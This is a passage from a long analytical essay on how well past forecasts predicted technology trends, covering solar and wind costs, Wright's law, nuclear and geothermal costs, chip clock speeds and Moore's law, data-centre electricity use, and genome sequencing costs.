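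But the models were also too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, their median forecasts were above the actual cost in 2019, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved. So extending the percentage rate removes only part of the error, and someone who followed the advice of the experts' critics exactly would still have underestimated the change.

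Six technologies are a small sample. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. This calculation assumes the six are independent, which they aren't. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, pointed out that the study covers a particular period and correlated technologies. The team also warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

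Other comparisons point the same way. Wind costs fell far more from 2015 to 2020 than specialists surveyed in 2015 had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Specialists in that paper's own survey expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had predicted. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. Both technologies became famous for getting cheaper, so they are weak evidence of how often experts are too pessimistic in general.

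Experts may also have social reasons to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Fear of ridicule can't explain the models' errors, because a regression calculates its forecast from data.

Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that widespread policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector, which raised the rate of improvement. Solar power fits this account and shows a modest upward trend break. Farmer and Lafond put the average fall in the cost of solar modules at about 10% a year from 1980, while Way and colleagues report that solar costs fell by 15% a year from 2010 to 2020. After ten years, a 10% annual fall leaves 35% of the original cost, while a 15% fall leaves 20%.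 The second figure covers whole solar power systems, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they suggest how a model that extended the old trend could forecast costs that were much too high.

Forecasts based on production may also have underestimated future production, and so expected too few doublings and too high a cost. The use of a successful technology typically follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that the standard ways of fitting such a curve to early data underestimate the final level, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. Correcting for it does not make every forecast more optimistic. Wagenvoort's new forecasting method projects more solar power in 2050 than nearly all the scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment, but less wind power than many of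 them.

### A bet on four technologies

Way and colleagues used Wright's law, with error ranges like Farmer and Lafond's, to estimate what it would cost to replace fossil fuels. They first reviewed past projections from integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate and which the IPCC relies on for its scenarios. Nine modeling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. At the average projected rate, solar systems in 2020 would have cost 77% of their 2010 cost, but they actually cost about 20% of it.

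Like the IEA's editions, these projections are not independent, since they come from nine teams in one comparison project. The modelers mostly did not make the mistake of holding costs level. Wright's law is widely used in such models, but the modelers usually add limits on how fast a technology can spread and a floor below which its cost cannot fall. They do this because many of the models compute the cheapest path assuming perfect knowledge of the future, and without limits that path would have solar panels built faster than is plausible. Way and colleagues consider these limits a likely reason for the errors. If so, the modelers used the right kind of curve but constrained it too tightly.

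A 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, made using plain Wright's law, was far more accurate than the projections the IEA and integrated assessment models made around the same time. This is stronger evidence than a backtest because the forecast was published before the outcome was known. Way and colleagues also ran backtests on solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most of the later costs of the first three fell within the 95% ranges, but the forecasts for electrolyzers were less accurate. These tests again used actual later production, and someone in 2010 who relied on the IEA's production forecasts instead would have done worse.

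They then compared three possible futures, in which fossil fuels disappear by around 2050, disappear by around 2070, or remain dominant. They estimated a roughly 80% chance that the fastest transition would cost less than no transition. The expected saving depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Excluding any benefit from avoiding climate damage, the saving is about $12 trillion at 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%.

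One objection to this result is that Way and colleagues focused on their four technologies partly because these had strong, well-documented records of improvement. A technology may have such a record partly through luck, which need not last. Way and colleagues can reply that improvement rates have persisted in the past, but much of the evidence for this comes from technologies that researchers selected because they had improved. Way and colleagues did make some cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as that electricity grids would never get cheaper.

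Critics can also object that Way and colleagues used no cost floors. They answer that they know of no evidence for floors, and that costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors in earlier models. That is a good argument against the floors modelers chose, but it doesn't show that no floor exists. Panels need materials, and solar prices rose a little in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive. "There could be floors these prices smash into on their way down," Gambhir said. If the transition is fast, Way and colleagues' 95% range for solar power in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. A floor at $10 or $15 would rule out the bottom of that range without affecting the top.

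Even people who favor learning curves don't simply extrapolate them. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* gives batteries a learning rate of 28% and production growth of 60% a year, and forecasts a cost of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. At that learning rate, falling from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings of cumulative production, which 60% annual growth would bring in about six years. The forecast must therefore assume that growth slows a great deal, and the assumption about when it slows matters at least as much as the learning rate.

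The hardest objection to Wright's law, which relates cost to production, concerns causation. Production may rise because the cost has fallen, since people buy more of what is cheap. Lafond and colleagues list this among the problems they did not address, and they cite research in which technologies improved a lot without much production. Way and colleagues concede that production does not directly cause costs to fall, but treat it as a measurable proxy for things that do, such as research and effort.

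Whether production or time drives costs down makes little difference to a forecast as long as cost and production keep moving together, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to subsidize a technology to make it cheaper. If costs fall with time anyway, the subsidy pays for more panels without making them cheaper. Way and colleagues repeated their analysis with costs that depend only on time and reached similar conclusions. The possibility that time drives the decline therefore weakens the case for subsidies as a way of lowering costs more than it weakens Way and colleagues' claim that a fast transition would save money.

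### Costs that rise with experience

Nuclear power shows most clearly why one cannot assume a learning rate. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite. Between 1956 and 2013, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330. Over roughly the same period, although the nuclear industry was gaining experience, the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants, which includes the cost of building them, rose by a factor of two or three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

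For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, whereas forecasts of solar costs were too high. If planners respond to the solar record by lowering every cost forecast, they will make forecasts like the nuclear ones even less accurate.

Wright's law can describe a rising cost if the learning rate is negative. At −20%, each doubling of production makes the next unit 20% more expensive. A forecaster who estimates the rate from nuclear power's own record will therefore get a sensible answer now. Way and colleagues did this and found that, at a discount rate of 1.4%, a transition built mainly on nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than no transition. But when only a few plants exist, nobody can reliably tell the sign of the rate, and a forecaster who borrows a learning rate of 20% from other technologies will expect the cost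 to fall when it is about to rise.

Geothermal power may become a similar case. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) lists all 514 plants built over seventy years, 206 of them with cost data, and estimates a learning rate of −20%, with a 90% interval from −41% to −3%. Yet in 2024 the IEA, relying on expert elicitation, projected that geothermal costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035, a sharp break from the historical trend. At a learning rate of 20%, that would take more than seven doublings of cumulative capacity, or a roughly 150-fold increase.

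The experts may have a good reason, because their hopes rest partly on new methods, such as fracking techniques that open up hot rock where water does not flow naturally. If these methods count as a new technology, they start from a tiny base and can quickly double many times, which they can't do if they share the old technology's curve. *The structure of technological learning* examines this kind of choice for hydrogen electrolyzers and finds that equally defensible assumptions about how learning is shared give materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

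Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 geothermal specialists to find out why costs had risen. Developers used up the best sites first. Underground conditions and regulations differ from place to place, so each project needs its own design, and drilling crews cannot easily apply what they learned at one site to another. Solar panels, by contrast, are nearly the same everywhere. Geothermal costs fell 18% with each doubling of experience in the United States but rose steeply in New Zealand and Indonesia. Researchers have also blamed complex designs for the poor record of nuclear plants, and Farmer and Lafond note that making nuclear power safer has added to its cost.

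### Asking experts different questions

If experts know a lot about a technology but forecast its cost badly, one remedy is to improve how they forecast. Some researchers have proposed a procedure that alternates between technical specialists and people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. In their pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

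This addresses a real fault, since experts' ranges have been too narrow. But a wider range is better only if it contains the outcome more often, and the pilot result is only about width. Widening a range also doesn't help much if its center is in the wrong place. For solar power, experts would have had to lower their whole forecast.

A second remedy is to stop asking experts for future costs. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) does this for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which are too new to have a useful cost record. It breaks each machine into components and compares them with mature technologies by how complex the design is and how much it has to be customized for each site. It then assigns each component the learning rate that similar technologies have had. Mueller and colleagues used the same framework, with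 ratings from experts, and concluded that the new kinds of geothermal power are unlikely to get cheaper worldwide as fast as other renewables did.

The method is useful because a specialist can judge how complicated a machine is today, whereas nobody can observe its cost in 2050. It also deals directly with the nuclear problem, because it assigns a low learning rate from the start to a complex plant that needs a new design at every site. For direct air capture, it gives costs of $341 to $374 per tonne of carbon dioxide removed, depending on the technology, once the industry can remove a billion tonnes a year. The 90% ranges are wide, running from $230 to $835 for one technology.

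The researchers checked their method against past data before applying it, but they already knew which complex technologies had stayed expensive. The method's forecasts for direct air capture will remain untested until many of the machines have been built.

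## Trends that end: processor speed, chip density and data-centre electricity

Forecasters of solar and wind costs mostly went wrong by expecting costs to fall more slowly than they had been. In computing, the status quo was exponential growth, so people who extended it risked overestimating future growth. Processor speed stopped growing quite abruptly in the mid-2000s, although the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

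### Why shrinking a transistor made it faster

A processor's clock speed, measured in gigahertz (GHz), is how many billion steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest chips ran at 0.1 GHz in 1991, 2.0 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2005, according to *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005).

Much of this gain came from making transistors smaller. A transistor is a switch: the voltage on a part called the gate turns a current on or off, and a very thin insulating layer keeps the gate apart from the current. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, S. Their paper became the industry's guide for decades, as Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, recounts. With S at 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, the argument runs as follows:

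1. Each transistor takes up 1/S² of its former area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The gate's capacitance C, meaning the charge it holds per volt, falls by a factor of S. So does the current I.
3. The time a transistor needs to switch is proportional to C × V / I, where V is the voltage. It falls by a factor of S, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. The power that switching uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where f is the clock speed. It changes by (1/S) × (1/S²) × S = 1/S², which is half.
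5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each use the same total power as before.

Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It allowed more transistors and a faster clock without a hotter chip, but only while the voltage kept falling. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by a factor of 1.4, each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. After five generations, a chip would use 32 times as much. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calculated that going from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold.

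The decline in supply voltage nearly stopped at around 1 volt. The threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on has to fall along with the supply voltage. But as the threshold falls, the transistor switches off less completely, and the leakage current grows exponentially. The insulating layer was also becoming too thin. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the start of serious leakage at a thickness of less than seven atoms, and Intel had gone down to three or four.

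None of this surprised engineers. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online inquiry into the episode, notes that Dennard's 1974 paper already conceded that the leakage behavior "does not scale as desired". But nobody knew whether someone would find a way around the problem in time.

### The gigahertz that never came

Chip makers planned around a 15-year outlook that trade associations in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced together. This table gives the maximum clock speeds, in GHz, from two editions of that outlook, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition*.

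| Year | 2001 roadmap | 2005 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 |

By September 2006 Keast had reported that Intel's processors had stalled near 4 GHz. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts. The 2005 projection for 2020 was therefore more than ten times too high, while a no-change forecast of 3.8 GHz would have been off by less than a factor of two.

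In July 2005, when the stall was already beginning, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments described the new roadmap as "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005).

The roadmap committees had reasons for their forecasts. Until 2000 they expected clock speed to double with each generation, with half of the gain coming from faster transistors and half from splitting the work into smaller steps. In 2001 they recognized that the second source was running out and dropped it. Their previous roadmap's forecast of 2.1 GHz for 2001 was just coming true, as Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported. Their 2005 edition projected growth of about 17% a year after 2007, the same rate at which Intel's clock speeds had grown from 2001 to 2005. Clock speeds had also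 flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, until a new type of transistor revived their growth. A slide by Naffziger (2006) read, "We've been bailed out by technology in the past."

The 2005 edition raised its clock-speed projections for 2007 and later just as actual speeds were stalling. In 2007 the committees revised the projections toward the latest data, but not far enough. They cut the growth rate to about 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz, which still implies nearly 13 GHz in 2020.

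The committees had a defense much like the IEA's. They wrote the 2001 roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", as a list of what engineers would have to achieve to stay on trend. They colored cells red where no manufacturing method was known, and warned that it would be a serious mistake to read every number as "on the road to sure implementation". But the foreword to the 2005 edition says that the document "predicts the main trends" of the industry, so it seems fair to score the roadmap as a forecast.

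The 2001 committees wrongly assumed that the voltage of fast chips would fall to 0.4 volts by 2016. Because power depends on the square of voltage, a chip designed for 0.4 volts but running at 1 volt would need about six times the power. Industry insiders were asked in the online inquiry whether the old figures were failed predictions or merely ambitious targets. Dennard replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added that betting against Moore's Law "was often a losing game".

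Intel made the same kind of error in both directions. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, told a conference that chips built on existing trends would soon use impossible amounts of power. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), he said they would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. Yet in his accompanying paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), he still predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. He also recalled a forecast Intel made in 1989 by extrapolating 20 years of data.

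| Intel's forecast | Transistors forecast | Transistors reached | Clock forecast | Clock reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, for 2000 | 50 million | 42 million in 2001 | Over 0.25 GHz | 2.0 GHz in 2001 |
| 2001, for 2010 | 1 billion | 1.7 billion in 2005 | 20–30 GHz | 3.8 GHz in 2005, then a stall |

Intel's engineers forecast clock speeds that were too low in 1989 and too high in 2001, so raising the second forecast to correct for the first error would have made it worse. Their transistor forecasts were much closer, somewhat too high for 2000 and too low for 2010, which suggests that the clock-speed errors had more to do with the quantity being forecast than with how bold the engineers were.

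### The many ends of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, about every two years from the mid-1970s. Engineers have predicted its end for most of its history. Moore agreed on stage that he had done so himself, and Gelsinger told him, "We didn't listen to you" (Moore and Gelsinger, 2007).

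The table lists some dated statements beside Intel's later chip generations, which engineers name by a nominal size in nanometers (nm). The generations' dates come from *Emerging Technologies and Moore's Law*, slides by an Intel executive (Mayberry, 2010).

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | The engineer Alec Broers sets out limits on how finely light can print a circuit | Manufacturers were still printing with light at 32 nm in 2009 |
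| 1999 | Roadmap committees warn of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005 | 65 nm chips in 2005 |
| 2001 | The committees say the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003 | 90 nm chips in 2003 |
| 2001 and 2005 | The committees expect transistors per chip to double only every three years | A new generation every two years until at least 2009 |
| 2003 | Moore (2003) lists generations down to 30 nm, followed by question marks | 32 nm chips in 2009, and several smaller generations since |

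The 2005 roadmap was too pessimistic about the number of transistors and far too optimistic about their speed. The same experts made both errors about the same chips, so a general tendency toward optimism or pessimism is unlikely to explain either.

Most of the statements in the table were conditional, so they aren't strictly false alarms. The committees said that an obstacle *could* stop progress if nobody found a solution, and they published the warning so that somebody would look for one. Intel spent about ten years on a replacement for the leaking insulating layer, with dead ends and failures along the way, according to Mayberry's slides, and introduced it in 2007. The new layer leaked less than a twenty-fifth as much, which let transistors keep shrinking. It didn't fix the separate problem of leakage through transistors that never quite switch off, so voltage stayed where it was and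 clock speeds did not resume their rapid rise. Even an engineer who understood both problems perfectly in 2000 could not have known that transistors would keep shrinking but clock speeds would not keep climbing.

Mayberry was also telling an audience that Intel would overcome its obstacles, so he naturally picked warnings that had failed. His own schedule had 11 nm chips arriving in 2015 and 8 nm chips in 2017, but Intel didn't ship its 10 nm generation in volume until 2019. Competitors had taken the lead by then, so density kept rising across the industry even though Intel, the company best known for Moore's law, had fallen behind its own trend.

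Whether Moore's law has ended depends a good deal on whether it refers to the number of transistors on a chip or the cost of each one. The number kept growing long after the end dates predicted in the table. The cost per transistor equals the cost of a given area of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. The 2001 roadmap aimed to cut this cost by 29% a year by doubling the number of transistors every two years at a constant price per chip. If the silicon becomes 50% more expensive while density doubles, the cost per transistor falls by only 25%. If the silicon becomes twice as expensive, the cost per transistor doesn't fall at all, and density can double for years without making computing cheaper.

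Once clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, as Gelsinger had recommended in 2001. He cited a rule of thumb that a more elaborate processor with twice the area gives only 1.4 times the performance, whereas two simple ones come close to doubling it on work that can be split up. A program whose steps must run in order gains little from a second processor. A planner in 2005 who expected computing to keep getting faster at the old rate would therefore have been badly wrong about such programs, but roughly right about work that splits well, including AI, where total computing capacity has grown very fast.

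### Half of the grid

Computers' electricity use equals the amount of computing multiplied by the energy used per computation, and both follow exponential trends. If computing grows by 30% a year and the energy per computation falls by 23%, electricity use stays flat. If computing then speeds up to 50% annual growth while efficiency improves at the same rate as before, electricity use grows by about 15% a year. A long flat period can therefore end quickly even if neither trend changes much.

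The best-known forecast in this field erred in the opposite direction from the IEA's solar forecasts. On 31 May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999). They estimated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 8% of American demand, and that making and running other computers and chips brought the total to 13%. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes their prediction that half of the grid would soon be powering the digital economy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives the prediction's time horizon as one decade, but a 2001 press release from the same laboratory gives it as two.

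Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use at the time should itself have raised doubts. Dividing 290 billion kilowatt-hours by 100 million devices gives 2,900 each, equivalent to a constant draw of 330 watts. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo by Jonathan Koomey and four colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory, examined the assumptions and found the estimate too high by about a factor of eight. A later study, summarized in *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, found that all office equipment in the country used about 2% of the country's electricity. The laboratory's own forecast for 2000, published five years earlier, came within 15% for comparable commercial uses. It missed mainly because more people than expected left their machines on at night.

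To get from 13% to half of the total in ten years, computing's share would have to grow by about 14% a year, which is fast but not absurd for a new technology. The same growth from 2% would give less than 8%, so most of the error was already in the starting point. National statistics also suggested the forecast was wrong. Koomey's *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* credits the energy analyst Joe Romm with showing that American electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000, as the internet spread, than in the four years before.

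Mills had defenders. Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, asked whether he was a "prophet in his own time". But a federal report in 2007 estimated that data centers, the buildings full of servers that run the internet, used 1.5% of American electricity and would use 2.9% by 2011 if historical trends continued. Even that projection was too high. Data centers' electricity use stayed almost flat from about 2010 to 2016, as companies moved their work to large, efficient data centers and ran more of it on each server. Intel's own estimate, in Mayberry's slides, was that 21 servers from 2009 could replace 184 from 2005 and cut energy costs by 92%.

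In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory, which had been right about Mills, projected that slow growth would continue, with data centers using 73 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2020, up from an estimated 70 in 2014. Then companies began to install large numbers of servers with the specialized chips that AI needs. In a report to Congress in December 2024, the laboratory estimated that data centers had used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, which was 4.4% of national electricity use. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the national total.

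Data-centre electricity use rose by 100 TWh from 2018 to 2023, reaching 176 TWh. Another increase of 100 TWh would bring it to 276 TWh in 2028, below the bottom of the laboratory's range. Growth by the same factor as before would bring it to about 408 TWh, well inside the range. The range therefore allows for growth slower or faster than the recent 18% a year, but not for use to stay flat or to grow only by the same yearly amount as before.

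The IEA, which long projected flat solar additions, is now extending an exponential trend too. In April 2025 it projected that electricity use by data centers worldwide would grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or around 15% a year, slightly faster than in the years before. People who expect these figures to prove too high are also extending a trend, the efficiency gains of the 2010s. Both views have a precedent, since efficiency gains offset rapid growth in computing before 2018 but have not done so since.

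Huber and Mills's 1999 forecast that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity was far too high, whether they meant within one decade or two. Data centers are a narrower category than the digital economy, but their share was under 2% in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, far below half. A planner who had built power stations to meet the forecast would have waited a quarter of a century for even a fraction of the predicted demand.

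### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

The evidence is weaker for an often-repeated story about a forecast that was far too low. According to the story, the telephone company AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey in 1980 how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, an article in Reason by the economist Thomas Hazlett, puts the actual number at over 109 million but gives no source for the forecast.

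The versions differ. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says McKinsey predicted 900,000 subscribers in the United States and advised that the technology was not worth pursuing. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) says the prediction was 900,000 phones worldwide and that AT&T left the market as a result. It also notes that by 1999 the world was gaining 900,000 subscribers every three days, a comparison that dates back at least to an Economist article from that October. No version leads to a McKinsey report or an AT&T document, so nobody can check what the question was, which country it covered, or whether the figure came with a range.

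Pessimism about mobile phones was common at the time. RCR Wireless, a trade paper, reported in 1999 that early forecasts had put American subscribers at fewer than a million by 1990. The industry passed a million less than four years after its launch in October 1983. But commercial service had not begun in 1980, and the older car telephones had so few channels that the Bell System's New York network could serve only 545 subscribers in 1976. McKinsey would have had no trend in cellular subscriptions to extend, so even if the story is true, it is an example of misjudging a new market, not of status quo extrapolation.

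## Breaks in a trend: the cost of sequencing a genome

Processor clock speeds fell below their earlier steep trend. The clearest candidate for a break towards faster progress is the cost of sequencing a human genome. Sequencing means reading the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in a person's DNA. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), put the cost at $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the fall came in four years.

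### A plan that assumed fivefold gains

*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) traces the first cost estimate to a 1985 workshop, whose participants expected sequencing a human genome to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years. Later workshops raised the figures steeply. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years.

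The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) judged existing methods too slow and expensive. A skilled worker could sequence 50,000 to 100,000 letters of DNA a year, at $1 to $2 each. At best, the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion, and sequencing the other species needed to make sense of it would double the cost. The report therefore advised against large-scale sequencing at first and recommended spending the early money on better methods. It outlined three five-year periods, with laboratories in each taking on work five times as complex as in the period before, at the same cost.

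A fivefold gain every five years cuts the cost per letter by about 28% a year, so the committee was planning on an exponential decline, though it called this "an ambitious undertaking". It expected little change only without a special effort, in which case the full sequence would not arrive "for many decades, if ever".

The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, after 13 years instead of the planned 15. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a plan of $3 billion. Much of that went on maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. Sequencing the human genome itself cost about $450 million, or 15 cents a letter. The committee had also hoped for a capacity of a billion letters a year by 2000. In the six months to March 2002, the centers that NHGRI funded produced about 16 billion letters of raw sequence. They had to read each stretch about six times to get a reliable draft, so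 this amounts to more than 5 billion letters of genome a year. The committee's 15-year forecast was thus roughly right and slightly cautious, so a collection of failed predictions would leave it out.

Doubts about the schedule persisted in the 1990s. The futurist Ray Kurzweil often tells of skeptics who saw 1% of the genome finished after seven years and concluded that the whole would take 700. The skeptics are unnamed, so the story is weak evidence of what experts thought, but the arithmetic shows why people might have worried. When the committee reported, databanks held about 2 million letters of human sequence, or 0.07% of the genome. To finish in 15 years, that total had to grow by 63% a year. At that pace, only 9% would have been finished after ten years, and anyone extrapolating from the average yearly output would have expected the rest to take another century.

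### From fragments in a gel to millions of pieces at once

Until late 2007, the costs in NHGRI's data come from a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger and colleagues published in 1977. It works by sorting fragments of DNA by length:

1. A laboratory takes many copies of a short piece of DNA, and an enzyme builds new strands along them.
2. The laboratory mixes in a few altered letters that stop a strand from growing. An altered A stops some strands at the first A, some at the second and so on, which leaves a set of fragments ending at every A. Altered versions of C, G and T do the same for the other letters.
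3. An electric field pulls the fragments through a gel. Shorter fragments move faster, and the gel can separate two that differ by a single letter.
4. Noting which letter ends each fragment, from the shortest to the longest, gives the sequence.

One pass yields only a few hundred letters. Covering the genome six times in pieces of 500 letters takes 36 million passes. Engineers later replaced radioactive labels with fluorescent dyes, and slabs of gel with thin tubes called capillaries, but each tube still handled one piece at a time.

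The second generation of machines dropped the sorting step. These machines fix millions of pieces of DNA to a surface and build a new strand on each one at the same time. After each round of chemistry, a detector records the letter just added to each strand. Each round therefore reads one letter from every piece, which spreads the cost of the chemicals and the machine over millions of pieces.

The new machines read only 75 to 150 letters of each piece, and short pieces are hard to put in order. NHGRI therefore assumed that laboratories would have to cover the genome 30 times instead of six. But by then laboratories could lay the pieces along the existing human sequence, which is much easier than assembling a genome from nothing, so the first genome helped to make later ones cheap.

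### Testing for a break

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, gives the full series of NHGRI's cost estimates. The yearly rates here are calculated from those figures.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since the date above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | – |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 35% |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | 95% |
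| October 2011 | $7,743 | 72% |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 37% |
| May 2022 | $525 | 12% |

From October 2007 to October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by 82% a year, compared with 35% a year before and 22% a year afterwards.

Extending the earlier trend from October 2007 would have produced a forecast of about $1.3 million for October 2011. The actual cost was lower by a factor of more than 160. Under the random-walk formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on other technologies, a four-year forecast based on six yearly changes should typically miss by a factor of about 1.8, given the size of the yearly shocks up to 2007. The actual miss was more than eight times as large on a logarithmic scale. The solar forecasters could have done much better by following the trend, but even a perfect extrapolation would have missed the fall in sequencing costs almost completely. Recent data would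 have misled forecasters further, because the decline had slowed to 27% a year in the three years before the break.

The data have weaknesses. NHGRI estimated the cost of a human genome rather than adding up the bills for actual ones. It took the cost of a million letters of raw sequence, from whatever species the centers were working on, and multiplied it by the size of the human genome and the number of times a laboratory would have to cover it. The change also looks more sudden than it was, because second-generation machines came into use in 2006 and 2007 but their costs entered the series only in January 2008. From then on, the figures are for assembling a genome with the help of the existing human genome sequence, which is easier.

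The change in coverage, by contrast, made the fall in cost look smaller. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost of raw sequence fell 26-fold, but the estimated cost of a genome fell only about fivefold, because NHGRI now assumed 30-fold coverage. The other problems are unlikely to account for anything near a factor of 160, so the break was real, though probably less abrupt than it looks on the graph.

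### A target that came true

NIH had sought a fall of this kind three years before it started. In February 2004, when it estimated that sequencing a mammal-sized genome cost $10 million to $50 million, it invited grant applications under two linked programs. The first aimed to cut the cost a hundredfold, and NIH thought a working demonstration, or even early commercial machines, might be possible within five years. The second aimed to cut it ten-thousandfold, to about $1,000, which NIH said would probably take "as much as ten years".

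Cutting a cost ten-thousandfold in ten years means cutting it by 60% a year. The cost in NHGRI's series fell by about 40% a year from September 2001 to January 2004, and at that rate it would have been about $170,000 in 2014. The $1,000 goal therefore required a large break from the trend.

The first goal was met on schedule. In 2010 NHGRI announced that the cost had fallen below $100,000 the year before, and its series shows $70,333 for October 2009. The $1,000 genome came somewhat late. The series shows $3,970 for January 2015 and first drops below $1,000 in February 2019. Still, the program's goals would have been far better forecasts than an extension of the trend.

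NIH's statements about the $1,000 genome were too cautious to count as forecasts, however. It said that reaching that price would need substantial fundamental research. Jeffery Schloss, who ran the program, told a reporter in 2004, "I think the science is ready, that we can make progress," according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. This commits him to very little. NIH also moved the date. When it reissued the call, a genome cost $5 million to $10 million, and NIH again placed the $1,000 genome about ten years ahead.

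NIH was also funding work to meet the goal. Schloss writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the program helped to fund versions of virtually all the new commercial sequencing technologies. NHGRI (2016) calls it the most successful technology development program in NIH's history. Both assessments come from people who were responsible for the program, but if they are even partly right, the target helped to cause the fall in cost, so the target is poor evidence that an outsider could have predicted such a fall. Ambitious targets are also not always met, as the chip industry's roadmaps for clock speed showed.

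Outsiders did have one good clue. In a series of calls for applications numbered for 2007, NIH said that some technologies with the potential to reach the first goal were already on the market or close to it. A forecaster who checked which machines were about to go on sale could have expected a sharp fall in cost before it appeared in the data.

The 1988 committee asked whether the next methods would bring "a quantum jump" or only an incremental improvement. It reported that experts were widely divided and that little research was going into fundamentally different methods. It also described George Church's method at Harvard for handling many samples at once, which could in principle yield 120,000 letters from a single gel. The committee saw that a break in the trend was possible, but it gave neither a date nor a probability.

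### Extending the steep part

By 2011 the steep fall had become the trend. *The $50 genome in 2014?* (Khan 2011) quotes the anthropologist John Hawks, who predicted that a rough genome, at only 4-fold coverage, would cost less than $100 before the end of 2014 and saw a good chance that it would cost less than $50. NHGRI's figures, scaled down in proportion from 30-fold coverage, give about $2,800 for such a genome in January 2011 and about $530 in January 2015.

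At the rate of the previous three years, a rough genome would have cost less than $4 by January 2015. Hawks forecast a considerable slowdown from that rate, but he was still too optimistic by a factor of at least five.

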